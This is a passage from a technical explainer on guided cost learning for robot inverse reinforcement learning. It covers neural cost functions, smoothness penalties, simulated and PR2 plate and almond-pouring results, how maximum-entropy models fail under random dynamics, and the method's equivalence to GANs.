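ε_new = ε · P / (2(P − R)).

ε stays the same if the robot achieves half the predicted improvement, grows fivefold if it achieves 90%, and halves if it achieves none.

In guided cost learning, the cost also changes between rounds, so a controller could improve and still appear to get worse because the new network assigns higher costs to everything. Finn and colleagues avoid this by measuring both P and R with the cost they used to make the update.

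### The neural cost

The cost at each time step is

c_θ(s_t, a_t) = ‖A y_t + b‖² + w‖a_t‖², with y_t = f_θ(s_t).

Here f_θ is a neural network that turns the state into a list of features y_t. Training adjusts the network, the matrix A and the vector b, while the torque weight w is fixed. For the plate, the network takes 18 numbers as input, which are the positions and velocities of three points on the gripper relative to the target. It has one hidden layer of 64 units and produces 100 features. In the simulated tasks, the cost had from about 3,000 parameters (for steering a point around obstacles) to 16,000 (for inserting a peg). These are small networks, and one of the ICML reviewers objected to the word "deep" in the paper's title.

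The torque penalty keeps Z finite. The last action of a run affects no later state, so without a penalty every final torque would have the same cost, and the integral over them would be infinite. With the penalty, the total cost is at least w times the sum of the squared torques, so Z is at most (π/w)³⁵⁰ for the 700 torques of the plate task.

This form of cost also suits the backward pass. Levine and Abbeel warn that a nonconvex cost can make Q_aa⁻¹ an invalid covariance, in which case they increase η until it is valid. The hidden units in Finn and colleagues' network compute max(z, 0), so within each of many regions the features are linear in the state and their squared norm is a convex quadratic. The second derivatives of the cost are therefore never negative in any direction within a region, and the torque penalty makes the second derivatives with respect to the actions strictly positive.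 The quadratic approximation is exact inside a region but does not capture the bend in the cost at the region's edge.

Finn and colleagues start training with f_θ as the identity function, so the features equal the inputs. A unit that computes max(z, 0) outputs zero when z is negative, so the first layer has two units for each input, one for z and one for −z. The difference between their outputs is the original number. Later layers start as identity matrices. The initial cost is therefore a quadratic function of the state, and training changes that shape only where the data require it. They found that this initialisation made the learned cost generalise better.

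### Two penalties on the shape of the cost

A network with thousands of parameters can fit 20 demonstrations in many ways, most of which are useless for controlling an arm. Earlier methods penalised large parameters. Finn and colleagues considered this insufficient for a neural network, because changing one parameter can affect the cost far more than changing another by the same amount. They penalised the behaviour of the cost along trajectories instead.

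The first penalty applies to demonstrations and samples. Write c_t for the cost of the state at step t. Then

g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [(c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1})]².

The abbreviation stands for "locally constant rate". A cost that falls steadily, such as 3, 2, 1, 0, has no penalty, while one that falls all at once, such as 3, 3, 0, 0, has a penalty of 9 + 9 = 18. Finn and colleagues wanted to remove rapid variation, which is often a sign of overfitting, and to make the cost easier to optimise. A cost that stays flat until the plate is in its slot gives the backward pass no slope to use.

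This penalty assumes that progress in the task is gradual. That is reasonable for moving a plate towards a rack, but less so for the moment of contact, when a small difference in speed decides whether the plate breaks. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes in cost are sometimes preferable, but slowly changing costs were adequate for all the behaviours they tested.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations:

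g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1)]².

According to the paper, this term encourages the cost to decrease strictly along a demonstration. However, the printed formula penalises only increases of more than 1 from one step to the next. It therefore gives no penalty to a cost that stays constant or rises by 0.9 at every step, or to any cost whose overall scale is small enough.

A penalty on the cost for failing to fall would have +1 in place of −1, and it would be zero only if the cost fell by at least 1 at every step. Because the cost cannot be negative, a 100-step demonstration would have to start at a cost of 99 or more to avoid the penalty. That would largely fix the scale of the cost, which in the maximum-entropy model represents how consistent the demonstrators are. We cannot tell from the formula which version Finn and colleagues ran.

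With either sign, the penalty is meant for tasks in which a goal is reached once. People who put a plate in a rack usually get steadily closer to finishing, even if the gripper does not move in a straight line. When someone stirs a pot, however, the spoon keeps returning to the same place. A cost that depends on the state must return to its earlier value there, so it cannot fall throughout the demonstration. Gleave and Toyer likewise regard the penalties and the form of the cost as particularly suited to the goal-reaching tasks on which Finn and colleagues tested the method.

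## Results in simulation and on a real robot

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a problem with a known answer and on three simulated tasks before using a real robot arm. They say earlier researchers had tried neural network cost functions only on small, synthetic problems.

### A point mass with a known answer

In the problem with a known answer, a point mass travels to the origin. Finn and colleagues drew 40 demonstrations from four linear-Gaussian trajectory distributions with different starting positions. Because they knew the true distributions, they could measure how far the algorithm's trajectories were from them.

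When the algorithm weighted the demonstrations by their true density, the KL divergence summed over 100 time steps was 230.66. With the Gaussian approximation that human demonstrations require, it was 272.71, an 18% increase that they considered small.

They describe the first result as very close to the true distribution, but 230.66 is not small in absolute terms. It averages 2.3 per step, which is the divergence between two equally wide Gaussians whose means are 2.1 standard deviations apart. If the true distributions were narrow, that divergence could still correspond to a tiny distance in space.

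They then removed two parts of the algorithm, one at a time. Without importance weights, the trajectories had roughly the right mean but far too much variance, because the learned cost was too flat. In the four-trajectory example, dropping the weights lowered θ from 1.73 to 0.73. A controller that matches this flatter cost ends 0.62 cm from the slot on average, three times as far as the demonstrators.

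Without the entropy term, the controller minimised expected cost alone, so the mean was again about right but the variance was zero.

Both changes preserved the mean, so a robot that only had to reach the origin might work without either part. The test shows that both parts are needed to recover the demonstrators' distribution, and therefore the scale of the cost. Finn and colleagues did not repeat these ablations on the harder tasks, so we do not know how much the weights contributed to the results there.

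### Three simulated tasks

The simulated tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Demonstrations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around obstacles in a plane | 4 | 40, from 32 starting positions | A complicated cost, though the dynamics are linear |
| Reach a target with a three-link arm in a plane | 10 | 20, from 12 starting poses | Physical obstacles |
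| Insert a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm | 26 | 20, from 16 set-ups | Contact and precision |

These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 20 to 32 demonstrations for the simulated tasks, which conflicts with the appendix's count of 40 for navigation. The 32 may be the number of starting positions.

A policy trained on a hand-written cost supplied the demonstrations. For the peg, that cost had the form

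w·d² + v·log(d² + α),

where d is the distance between the peg's two tips and their targets. The logarithm supplies the precision, because a squared distance is almost flat near its minimum. For illustration, take w = v = 1 and α = 0.0001, with d in metres. Moving the peg from 10 cm away to 1 cm away lowers the first term by 0.01 and the second by 3.9. The learned cost had to reproduce this steep drop from the demonstrations alone.

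The two baselines were relative entropy IRL, which samples from a fixed policy, and path integral IRL, which samples near the demonstrations and omits the weights. Both were designed for linear costs, so Finn and colleagues extended them to neural ones. The baselines' samples came from the same two controllers that guided cost learning started from, one random and one fitted to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues then tested each method on the task in four conditions. For the peg task, they measured the peg's final distance from the bottom of a hole 10 cm deep, so a distance above 10 cm meant that the peg was outside the hole.

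Guided cost learning handled harder tasks than either baseline. If anything, the comparison gave the baselines an advantage, because their sample totals excluded the extra samples used to train a policy on the learned cost function.

Giving the baselines more samples generally did not help. Finn and colleagues attribute this to all the samples coming from the same distribution. Suppose a random controller inserts the peg once in a million runs. Doubling the runs from 50 to 100 raises the chance of seeing an insertion from 0.005% to 0.01%. If training instead changes the controller so that it succeeds in one run out of ten, 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of including an insertion.

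A neural network cost can accidentally be too low for motions that have not been tried. A fixed controller also leaves these errors uncorrected, because it almost never produces those motions.

Inserting the peg required a penalty on the shape of the cost as well as better samples. Finn and colleagues used two such penalties and removed each in turn on the reaching and peg tasks. The penalty on sudden changes in cost made a large difference in all four settings, and without it the peg never went into the hole. The penalty meant to make the cost fall during a demonstration helped in three of the four. The algorithm's success on these tasks therefore depended partly on the assumption that progress is gradual.

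### Plates and almonds

For the physical experiments, Finn and colleagues used one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, the better of the two baselines in simulation. Both methods used the same kind of neural cost and the same penalties, and started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

A plate run counted as a success if the plate ended in the correct slot unbroken. The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. The robot had to keep its cup upright until it reached the target cup and then tip it. The target cup stood at a different position within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle in each of the 30 demonstrations.

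The robot was not given the target cup's position and had to infer it from camera images. A separate network reduced each image to two points. Finn and colleagues had trained that network beforehand, without labels, on 3,000 images from the demonstrations. The points and their velocities were part of the state, along with the arm's position and motion, so the cost function had to learn how they related to a good pour.

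The pouring score was the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup. All scores are averages over ten runs, and the pouring scores with a neural cost are also averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and cost function | Method | Controller trained along with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost | Runs used to learn the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural | Relative entropy IRL | – | 0% | 100 |
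| Plate, neural | Guided cost learning | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Almonds, affine | Relative entropy IRL | – | 0% | 150 |
| Almonds, affine | Guided cost learning | 0% | not tested | 120 |
| Almonds, neural | Relative entropy IRL | – | 10% | 150 and 150 |
| Almonds, neural | Guided cost learning | 84.7% | 34% | 75 and 130 |

On the plate task, the difference between the methods is clear despite the small number of runs. A method that succeeded in all ten runs has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for its true success rate, while one that failed in all ten has an interval of 0% to 31%.

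The 84.7% for pouring is the average share of almonds that reached the cup, about 12.7 of the 15 per run, not the share of runs that succeeded. Finn and colleagues report only this average, so we can't tell whether the robot spilled two or three almonds every time or poured perfectly in most runs and missed the cup in a few.

Comparing 84.7% with the baseline's 10% is also misleading. Relative entropy IRL does not produce a controller, so its 10% comes from a new controller trained on its finished cost. Guided cost learning reached 34% when tested the same way. Its learned cost was therefore better than the baseline's, but most of the difference between 10% and 84.7% came from keeping the controller it had trained while learning the cost.

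The affine cost is the sum of squares from before, with the raw inputs in place of the network's features, so it is a convex quadratic function of the state. It fails at pouring because the value of a convex function at the midpoint between two states is never higher than the average of its values at those states. Suppose the state consists only of the distance from the target cup and the tilt of the robot's cup. The motion starts at 30 cm with no tilt and ends at 0 cm with a tilt of, say, 120 degrees. At the midpoint, the cup is tilted by 60 degrees at a distance of 15 cm, and the almonds fall on the table. No choice of parameters can give this spill an especially high cost. A neural network can, because its features can change with the distance.

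Relative entropy IRL had already succeeded at ball-in-a-cup with hand-designed features. Its scores here are for raw inputs, a neural cost and about a hundred runs, and a careful engineer might have improved them.

Two tasks on one robot are a small sample, and the estimate of Z is hard to judge in either because Finn and colleagues report no effective sample sizes or other measure of how unequal the weights were. A controller that puts plates away does not show that the estimate was accurate, because a cost can lead to good behaviour even when the estimate of Z is poor, as in the racetrack experiment. The number of demonstrations is also uncertain, since the main text gives 25 to 30 for the robot tasks, while the appendix gives 20 for the plate and 30 for the almonds.

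They also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, without the separate network, but failed because, they explained, the problem was too underdetermined. Images from the demonstrations differ a lot from images of the robot's own runs, especially when a person guides the arm by hand. A large network could lower its loss just by detecting the person, and learn a cost unrelated to pouring. They suggested using methods from computer vision that make a network treat two sets of images as similar.

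### Why the pouring cost failed a new controller

The most informative result in the table is the drop from 84.7% to 34% in the share of almonds that reached the cup. The first controller learned to pour while the cost was still changing. Finn and colleagues got the lower figure when they froze the finished cost and trained a new controller on it for new cup positions.

In one sense, this is unsurprising, because the loss does not constrain the cost of motions that differ from both the demonstrations and the robot's own runs. Suppose a wrong motion that the robot has never tried has a cost 3 lower than that of a good pour, and there are equally many versions of each. The maximum-entropy model then makes the wrong motion e³ ≈ 20 times as likely, so a controller fully trained on the frozen cost produces it 95% of the time.

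While the cost and the controller train together, the next cost update can correct such an error as soon as the controller drifts towards the wrong motion. Because the cost is corrected every round, it only has to steer the controller in a useful direction from its current behaviour. If the cost is frozen and used to train a new controller, no later update can correct its errors.

The set-up of the pouring task probably made this worse. The demonstrations covered 30 cup positions, but during cost learning the robot practised with the cup in only one. For every other position, the data therefore included demonstrations but almost no failed pours to show what to avoid.

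The cost function for the plate task was learned from equally one-sided data, yet a new controller trained on it succeeded every time. The cost function's inputs were positions relative to the target slot, so when a plate hit the rack 2 cm to the left of one slot, the network also learned about the same mistake at every other slot. The pouring network received the gripper's position and the cup's position in the image as separate inputs, and had to learn the relation between them.

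The pouring test changed both the controller and the cup position, so we cannot tell from the 34% which change hurt performance. Later experiments with other methods show that a new controller alone can do so. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) successfully used IRL with 60,000 expert trajectories to train an agent to do a task in a desired manner. A new agent trained on the resulting reward did not acquire that manner, even on the same task with the same target.

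Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found the same problem with simulated walking robots. They trained new policies on rewards learned by a modern adversarial relative of guided cost learning, in the environment where the demonstrations came from. On a four-legged robot the new policy's true reward was negative, and on the others the new policies stopped improving well short of the expert's performance. They link this to the small policy updates that such methods use to save computation. These methods only adjust an existing policy after each change to the reward, so they don't test whether a new policy can learn from that reward, as a classical method in effect does by solving the whole control problem each time.

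Their remedy had three main parts. First, they trained the reward on trajectories from all past policies, which guided cost learning already did with its pool. Second, they averaged five reward networks, each trained on the runs of a different policy, so that one network's errors in unfamiliar states would matter less. Third, they restarted the policy at random moments during training, so that the data again included the poor behaviour of an untrained policy. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better, although learning was still slow on some robots.

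Unskilled runs matter when learning a cost because a new controller trained on that cost starts out unskilled. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They varied how long the policy trained while the reward was being learned, keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the policy did better, but new policies trained on the learned reward did worse. They suspect that the better policy produced too little bad behaviour for the reward to guide a beginner well. The PR2's first controller already followed the average demonstration, which is safer for a delicate plate but may have left the pouring cost with the same weakness.

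A useful reward can also come with a poor policy. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Arctic. With one method, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its destination in only 4% of test voyages, while a new policy trained on the frozen reward reached it in 59%. A simpler, linear reward produced the most realistic routes when they computed the routes directly from it, but a new policy trained on it learned to loiter in high-reward waters. The quality of a controller and the quality of the cost learned with it are therefore only weak evidence about each other.

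### Keeping the policy and discarding the cost

Finn and colleagues acknowledged that on complex tasks their learned costs explained the demonstrations only locally, and noted that none of the earlier sampling methods they tested had learned a good global cost either. They therefore kept the controller and discarded the cost. When the cup moves, the robot reruns the whole algorithm with the old demonstrations and the cup in its new place. On their hardest tasks, this succeeded more often than having the robot reuse a cost it had already learned.

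The algorithm requires less robot time than it may seem. For the two cup positions in the table, it needed 75 and 130 runs, or about six and eleven minutes of motion. Training a new controller on a finished cost function also takes robot runs, which the table leaves out, so the robot would have needed practice even with a perfect cost function.

They hoped to improve the cost by training controllers on a series of new versions of the task, until the pool contained failures from across those versions. At 100 runs for each of 30 cup positions, this would take a little over four hours of motion. All those runs would still come from the same arm, and neither PR2 task tested whether the cost transfers when the physics changes too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses that harder case. Earlier work had shown that a reward can transfer if the demonstrations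 come from sufficiently different dynamics.

McKinney and colleagues argue that keeping only the policy should not be called reward learning. They consider it policy learning, with the reward serving as a helpful bias during training. Their objection applies to the pouring task. A cost that works only for the controller trained alongside it cannot be reused on a different robot, and an engineer who inspects it learns little about what the demonstrators wanted. In the plate task, however, the learned cost did work for training new controllers.

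If the controller is the main result, the natural comparison is with a policy that copies the demonstrations, but Finn and colleagues compared their method only with other forms of IRL. Every experiment on the arm began with a controller fitted to the average demonstration. Their table of robot results omits that controller, so it does not show how much the learned cost added to plain imitation. Imitation has since become the usual choice. *PRISM* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant approach to robot manipulation and describes large models that build on it by predicting a robot's actions directly from images and written instructions.

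## What goes wrong when the environment is random

The formula exp(−cost)/Z treats the demonstrator as choosing a whole trajectory. This is harmless under the deterministic dynamics that the formula assumes. When outcomes also depend on chance, the demonstrator chooses only the actions, and the formula can assign trajectories probabilities that no behaviour could produce. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that maximising entropy over whole trajectories is valid only for deterministic transitions.

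Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a small example called RiskyPath, which they simplified from one by Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. A still simpler version has a single decision. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 1 or −100 with equal chance, so it can at best do as well as the safe one. (With rewards, exp(−cost) becomes exp(reward).)

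### Luck as a choice

Applied as it stands, exp(−cost)/Z ignores chance. The safe trajectory and the lucky risky one have the same reward, so each gets a probability of one half. The obvious repair is to multiply in the transition probabilities. Gammelli and colleagues still teach this version for random environments, and it is the one whose unknown dynamics cancel from the importance weights. In the example it gives the following:

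| Trajectory | Transition probability | exp(reward) | Product | Share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 67% |
| Risky, lucky | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 33% |
| Risky, unlucky | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The products add up to Z = 4.08. Under the model, the risky action has a probability of one third and almost always turns out well. No policy can achieve this, because half of all risky runs end at −100 under any policy. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that, in general, the maximum-entropy solution over whole paths may not split into a policy and the true dynamics.

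If the reward for the bad outcome is lowered from −100 to −1,000,000, the risky action still has a probability of one third. The probability that ten demonstrators all play safe is therefore (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, and no penalty on the bad outcome can raise it. So the model cannot represent ordinary caution as a dislike of the bad outcome.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential, where each one adds its logarithm to the reward. An agent in this model can in effect choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a lower reward. The reduction is log 2, or 0.69, for an outcome with a chance of one half, and only 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand outcome. Suppose a different gamble gives a reward of 10 once in a thousand times and −100 otherwise. The model assigns a probability of 89% to choosing it over the safe action, although no policy can get the 10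 in more than 0.1% of runs. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the same assumption as an agent that controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, and receives a penalty for departing from the true dynamics.

### Maximum causal entropy

The solution came from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They required each action to depend only on what has already happened, since a future state cannot influence an earlier action. Among the policies that match the demonstrators' average features, their model picks the one with the highest causal entropy,

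−E[Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)].

Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the actions, each given the state in which the agent takes it. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the transitions, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". A policy can therefore have higher trajectory entropy just by leading the agent into unpredictable situations. If all three outcomes in the example had the same reward, the policy with the highest trajectory entropy would take the risky action two-thirds of the time, only because that action ends in a coin flip, while the policy with the highest causal entropy would take it half the time.

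In the calculation, the two models differ in one step. With deterministic dynamics, the backward pass multiplies exp(−c) for each action by the partition function Z(s′) of the state that follows. If several states can follow, the two models average over them differently:

trajectory model: Z(s) = Σ_a exp(−c_θ(s, a)) · E[Z(s′)],

causal model: Z(s) = Σ_a exp(−c_θ(s, a)) · exp(E[log Z(s′)]).

The trajectory model takes the ordinary mean of Z(s′), which one very good outcome can dominate, while the causal model takes the geometric mean, which one terrible outcome can pull close to zero. For the risky action, the two values of Z(s′) are e¹ and e⁻¹⁰⁰. Their ordinary mean is 1.36, half the safe action's 2.72, so the trajectory model gives the risky action a probability of one third. Their geometric mean is exp(−49.5), or 3 × 10⁻²², so the causal model gives it a probability of about 10⁻²². When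 only one state can follow each action, the two means are equal, so the models give the same probabilities.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the causal model has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss of any model that predicts each action from what has happened so far, given the dynamics and the demonstrators' average features. Logarithmic loss is a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens. Ziebart and colleagues' earlier approach to random environments, which averaged over future states, has no such guarantee.

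One test of the causal model used a simulated helicopter with random dynamics and five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. A maximum-margin method produced a poor controller because no cost could make the demonstrations optimal. The best controller for the cost learned by the causal model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. This supports the causal model over maximum-margin methods, but the test did not include the trajectory model.

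### What happens to the weights

The guided cost learning paper says that a controller trained for low cost and high entropy converges to q(τ) ∝ exp(−c_θ(τ)), where all the importance weights are equal. Levine shows that when the dynamics are random and the agent can change only its policy, this objective leads to the causal policy instead. The two halves of the algorithm then fit different models, because the controller follows the causal model while the weights correct its samples towards the trajectory model.

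A short calculation shows what the weights do to a fully trained controller. Write V(s) for log Z(s) in the causal model. The causal policy is

π(a | s) = exp(−c_θ(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)).

Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory and dividing exp(−c_θ(τ)) by the result gives

w(τ) = exp(V(s_1)) · exp(Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})])).

Each term in the sum measures the luck of one step, meaning how much better the next state was than the average state that could have followed. If the dynamics are deterministic, every term is zero and every weight equals Z. Random dynamics give lucky runs larger weights than unlucky ones.

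In the example, no policy that ever takes the risky action can have constant weights, because a lucky run and an unlucky run include the same action, taken with the same probability, but have weights that differ by a factor of e¹⁰¹, or about 7 × 10⁴³. The policy with the lowest variance takes the risky action 41% of the time. A hundred of its runs are enough to estimate Z to within about 5%, but a fifth of them end at −100, so nobody would want to collect them on a robot.

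The trained sampler, by contrast, takes the risky action with probability 10⁻²², so every run in any realistic batch is safe and has a weight of 2.72. The estimate of Z is then also 2.72, while the true value is 4.08. As with the controller that always approached the slot from the left, the effective sample size does not reveal the error. A more flexible controller could have solved that problem, but here the estimate misses a third of Z even though the sampler's policy is optimal for its objective. Adding demonstrations to the samples does not help if the demonstrators also avoid the risk.

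Levine's derivation shows that with random dynamics, the highest achievable value of entropy minus expected cost is only a lower bound on log Z. In the example, that value is 1 and log Z is 1.41, so training cannot close the gap.

The wrong estimate happens to be useful because 2.72 is exp(V(s_1)), the causal model's normaliser. An algorithm that never samples the risky action therefore learns almost as if it used the causal model. The two errors cancel because the sampler can avoid all randomness by choosing the safe action.

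### Bad luck mistaken for a preference

When neither the controller nor the demonstrators can avoid bad luck, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose the plate slips 10% of the time, whatever the controller or the demonstrators do. Let a slip cost 2 and a clean placement 0. The weights are then e⁻² = 0.135 for a slip and 1 for a clean placement, so slips make up 1.5% of the total weight. The gradient for the cost of a slip is the share of slips in the demonstrations minus their weighted share in the samples, 0.10 − 0.015 = +0.085, so gradient descent lowers the cost. It stops when the weighted share reaches 10%, which happens when a slip costs the same as a clean placement, so the learned cost wrongly implies that people don't mind dropping plates.

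The causal model leads to a different gradient. Gleave and Toyer derive its second term as the unweighted average over runs of the causal policy. Slips then make up 10% of both terms, so the gradient is zero and the cost of a slip does not change. This is the right result, because behaviour that nobody could change is not evidence of what people want.

Dropping the weights works only if the controller is fully trained, but guided cost learning improves its controller by only one step per round. Samples from a controller that is not fully trained for the current cost need a correction, which in the causal model is the ratio of the causal policy's action probabilities to the controller's. The numerator is proportional to exp(−c_θ(τ)) only when the dynamics are deterministic. When they are random, computing the numerator requires the causal policy, and finding that policy means solving the control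 problem that importance sampling was supposed to avoid.

### Nearly deterministic tasks

In their follow-up paper, Finn and colleagues reply that the analysis "largely remains the same" for random dynamics. They argue that θ does not affect the conditional probabilities of the states, which therefore factor out of all likelihood ratios. This is true of the causal model but not of the trajectory model with the transition probabilities multiplied in. In that trajectory model, the probability of a good outcome after the risky action depends on the rewards and is practically 1 instead of one half.

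A better defence is that many robot tasks are close to deterministic. The trained controller put the plate in its slot in all ten test runs, so chance cannot have mattered much. When randomness changes the later costs only a little, the two ways of averaging differ by about half the variance of V(s′). If V(s′) has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is 0.005, which is negligible compared with the other errors in a neural cost. If the error is the same for every action, it does not affect which action is chosen.

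However, the trajectory model can go badly wrong even when a task is almost deterministic, if the rare outcome is costly enough. Suppose a fast motion breaks the plate 1% of the time, at a cost of 100. The expected cost of the breakage is 1, but the trajectory model counts it as −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and would count a cost of a million the same. The model is safe to use for small random variations around a motion, but not for tasks in which people act carefully to avoid a rare disaster.

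### Guarantees that still need determinism

Later methods can start from the causal model. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) say in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), builds on this model, although their distribution over trajectories includes the transition probabilities as factors. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish single steps in the demonstrations from steps taken by the policy. Gleave and Toyer confirm that one can derive AIRL from the causal model, but many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments.

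By one of these results, AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and further conditions hold. The proof uses a function of the current and next states that measures how good each action was. With random dynamics, such a function may not exist. If the safe action and a lucky risky run end in the same state, the function gives them the same score, even though the safe action was better. For random dynamics, Fu and colleagues suggest treating the score as an estimate from a single sample.

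*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the observed next state with an average over all possible next states, computed from a learned model of the dynamics. The risky action's score then includes the chance of −100 even when the observed run avoided it.

| Result | With random dynamics |
|---|---|
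| The average weight is Z | Holds for the trajectory model, if the policy can take every action |
| A fully trained sampler has equal weights | Fails in general |
| The best value of entropy minus expected cost is log Z | Only a lower bound |
| The gradient is the demonstrations' average minus the trained policy's | Holds for the causal model |
| Training AIRL's classifier maximises the likelihood, if the policy is already optimal for the current reward | Gleave and Toyer assume determinism; Zhan and colleagues do not, for their version |
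| AIRL recovers a reward that depends only on the state | Proved only for deterministic dynamics |

Zhan and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, with and without random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each step. With noise and only ten demonstrations, their policy scored 2,509 on a two-legged walker, compared with 1,171 for AIRL and 3,109 for the expert. Their figures don't clearly support their conclusion that existing methods struggle in random environments. With 1,000 demonstrations, adding noise raised AIRL's score from 80% to 93% of the expert's on the walker, and from 24% to 64% on the half-cheetah, another running robot. The noise also made the experts much worse, so AIRL had a lower score to match.

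Their method also trains its policy partly on simulated runs from the learned dynamics, and they credit these runs with much of its efficiency. Its higher scores therefore may not come from the causal model alone. Noise of the same size at every step is also a mild form of randomness. A stronger test would have the demonstrators choose between a safe action and a gamble, as in RiskyPath, where the two models differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

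## The equivalence with generative adversarial networks

Guided cost learning alternates between two updates. One raises the cost of the controller's runs relative to the demonstrations, and the other changes the controller so that its runs have lower cost. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) had introduced a method with the same alternation for producing images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator outputs the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. One update improves the discriminator's classification, and the other changes the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If the data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), which is ½ for every image when p = q.

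In a November 2016 follow-up paper, Finn and colleagues proved that a GAN that generates robot trajectories becomes a version of guided cost learning after one change to its discriminator.

### The structured discriminator

A GAN's discriminator normally has to learn the whole ratio p/(p + q), because nobody can compute the density of an image under a typical generator. For a robot policy, however, we know the density of every trajectory. Finn and colleagues therefore fill in q and let the discriminator learn only the density of the demonstrations, for which they use the maximum-entropy model:

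D(τ) = [exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

Here Z is a single adjustable number that the program learns along with θ. Nothing forces it to equal the partition function.

In the four-trajectory example, the run that ends 1 cm from the slot has a cost of 1, and a uniform controller produces it with probability 0.25. Since Z is 1.51, the model assigns it probability 0.368/1.51 = 0.244, so the discriminator outputs 0.244/(0.244 + 0.25) = 0.49. It outputs 0.73 for a run that reaches the slot and 0.02 for one that ends 5 cm away.

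Dividing the top and bottom by q/Z gives D = w/(w + Z), where w is the importance weight. The discriminator therefore outputs 1/2 for a trajectory exactly when its weight equals Z. This holds for every trajectory when the sampler matches the model.

The change is easy to program. A standard classifier computes the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), and converts them into a probability with a sigmoid function. Here the log-odds are

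−c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ),

so one only has to subtract log q(τ) before the sigmoid and use −log Z as an adjustable constant. (When the paper applies the idea to energy-based models in general, it prints the energy with the wrong sign, which would make likely samples look generated.)

An ordinary discriminator's optimal output is p/(p + q), where p is the demonstrators' density and q is the generator's, so it has to change whenever the generator does. The structured discriminator is optimal when exp(−c_θ)/Z equals p, regardless of q. Finn and colleagues expected this to make training more stable.

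### The best Z is an importance-sampling estimate

The discriminator's loss is the standard one for a classifier:

L_D = E_demo[−log D(τ)] + E_q[−log(1 − D(τ))].

Write p_θ for exp(−c_θ)/Z. Substituting the formula for D gives

L_D = E_demo[c_θ] + log Z − E_q[log q] + E_demo[log(p_θ + q)] + E_q[log(p_θ + q)].

Increasing log Z lowers log p_θ by the same amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to log Z is

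1 − E_demo[D] − E_q[D].

At the minimum, the average output on demonstrations and the average output on the controller's runs add up to one. Now let E_μ be the average over an equal mixture of demonstrations and runs. The condition becomes E_μ[2D] = 1, and multiplying it by Z gives

Z = E_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / (½p_θ(τ) + ½q(τ))].

This is the importance-sampling estimate for samples mixed with demonstrations, except that the model's density p_θ replaces the demonstrators' unknown density. Z also appears on the right-hand side, inside p_θ, so the formula does not give Z directly. But the loss is convex in log Z, so gradient descent finds the solution.

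### The cost gradients agree

Differentiating the same loss with respect to θ gives

dL_D/dθ = E_demo[dc_θ/dθ] − E_μ[p_θ/(½p_θ + ½q) · dc_θ/dθ].

The loss of guided cost learning, with the same substitute for the demonstrators' density, is

L = E_demo[c_θ] + log E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/(½p_θ + ½q)].

Treat the denominator ½p_θ + ½q as a fixed number for each trajectory. The gradient is then

dL/dθ = E_demo[dc_θ/dθ] − E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/(½p_θ + ½q) · dc_θ/dθ] / E_μ[exp(−c_θ)/(½p_θ + ½q)].

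If Z is at its optimum, the last expectation equals Z. Dividing exp(−c_θ) by Z gives p_θ, so the two gradients are the same, and a gradient step that improves the classifier is also a step of cost learning.

### The generator's loss is the sampler's objective

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed two losses for the generator. One is E_q[log(1 − D)], the part of the discriminator's loss that the generator can influence, with its sign reversed. The other is E_q[−log D], which gives a stronger signal early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises generated samples. Finn and colleagues add the two together:

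L_G = E_q[log(1 − D) − log D].

The expression in brackets is minus the log-odds, so

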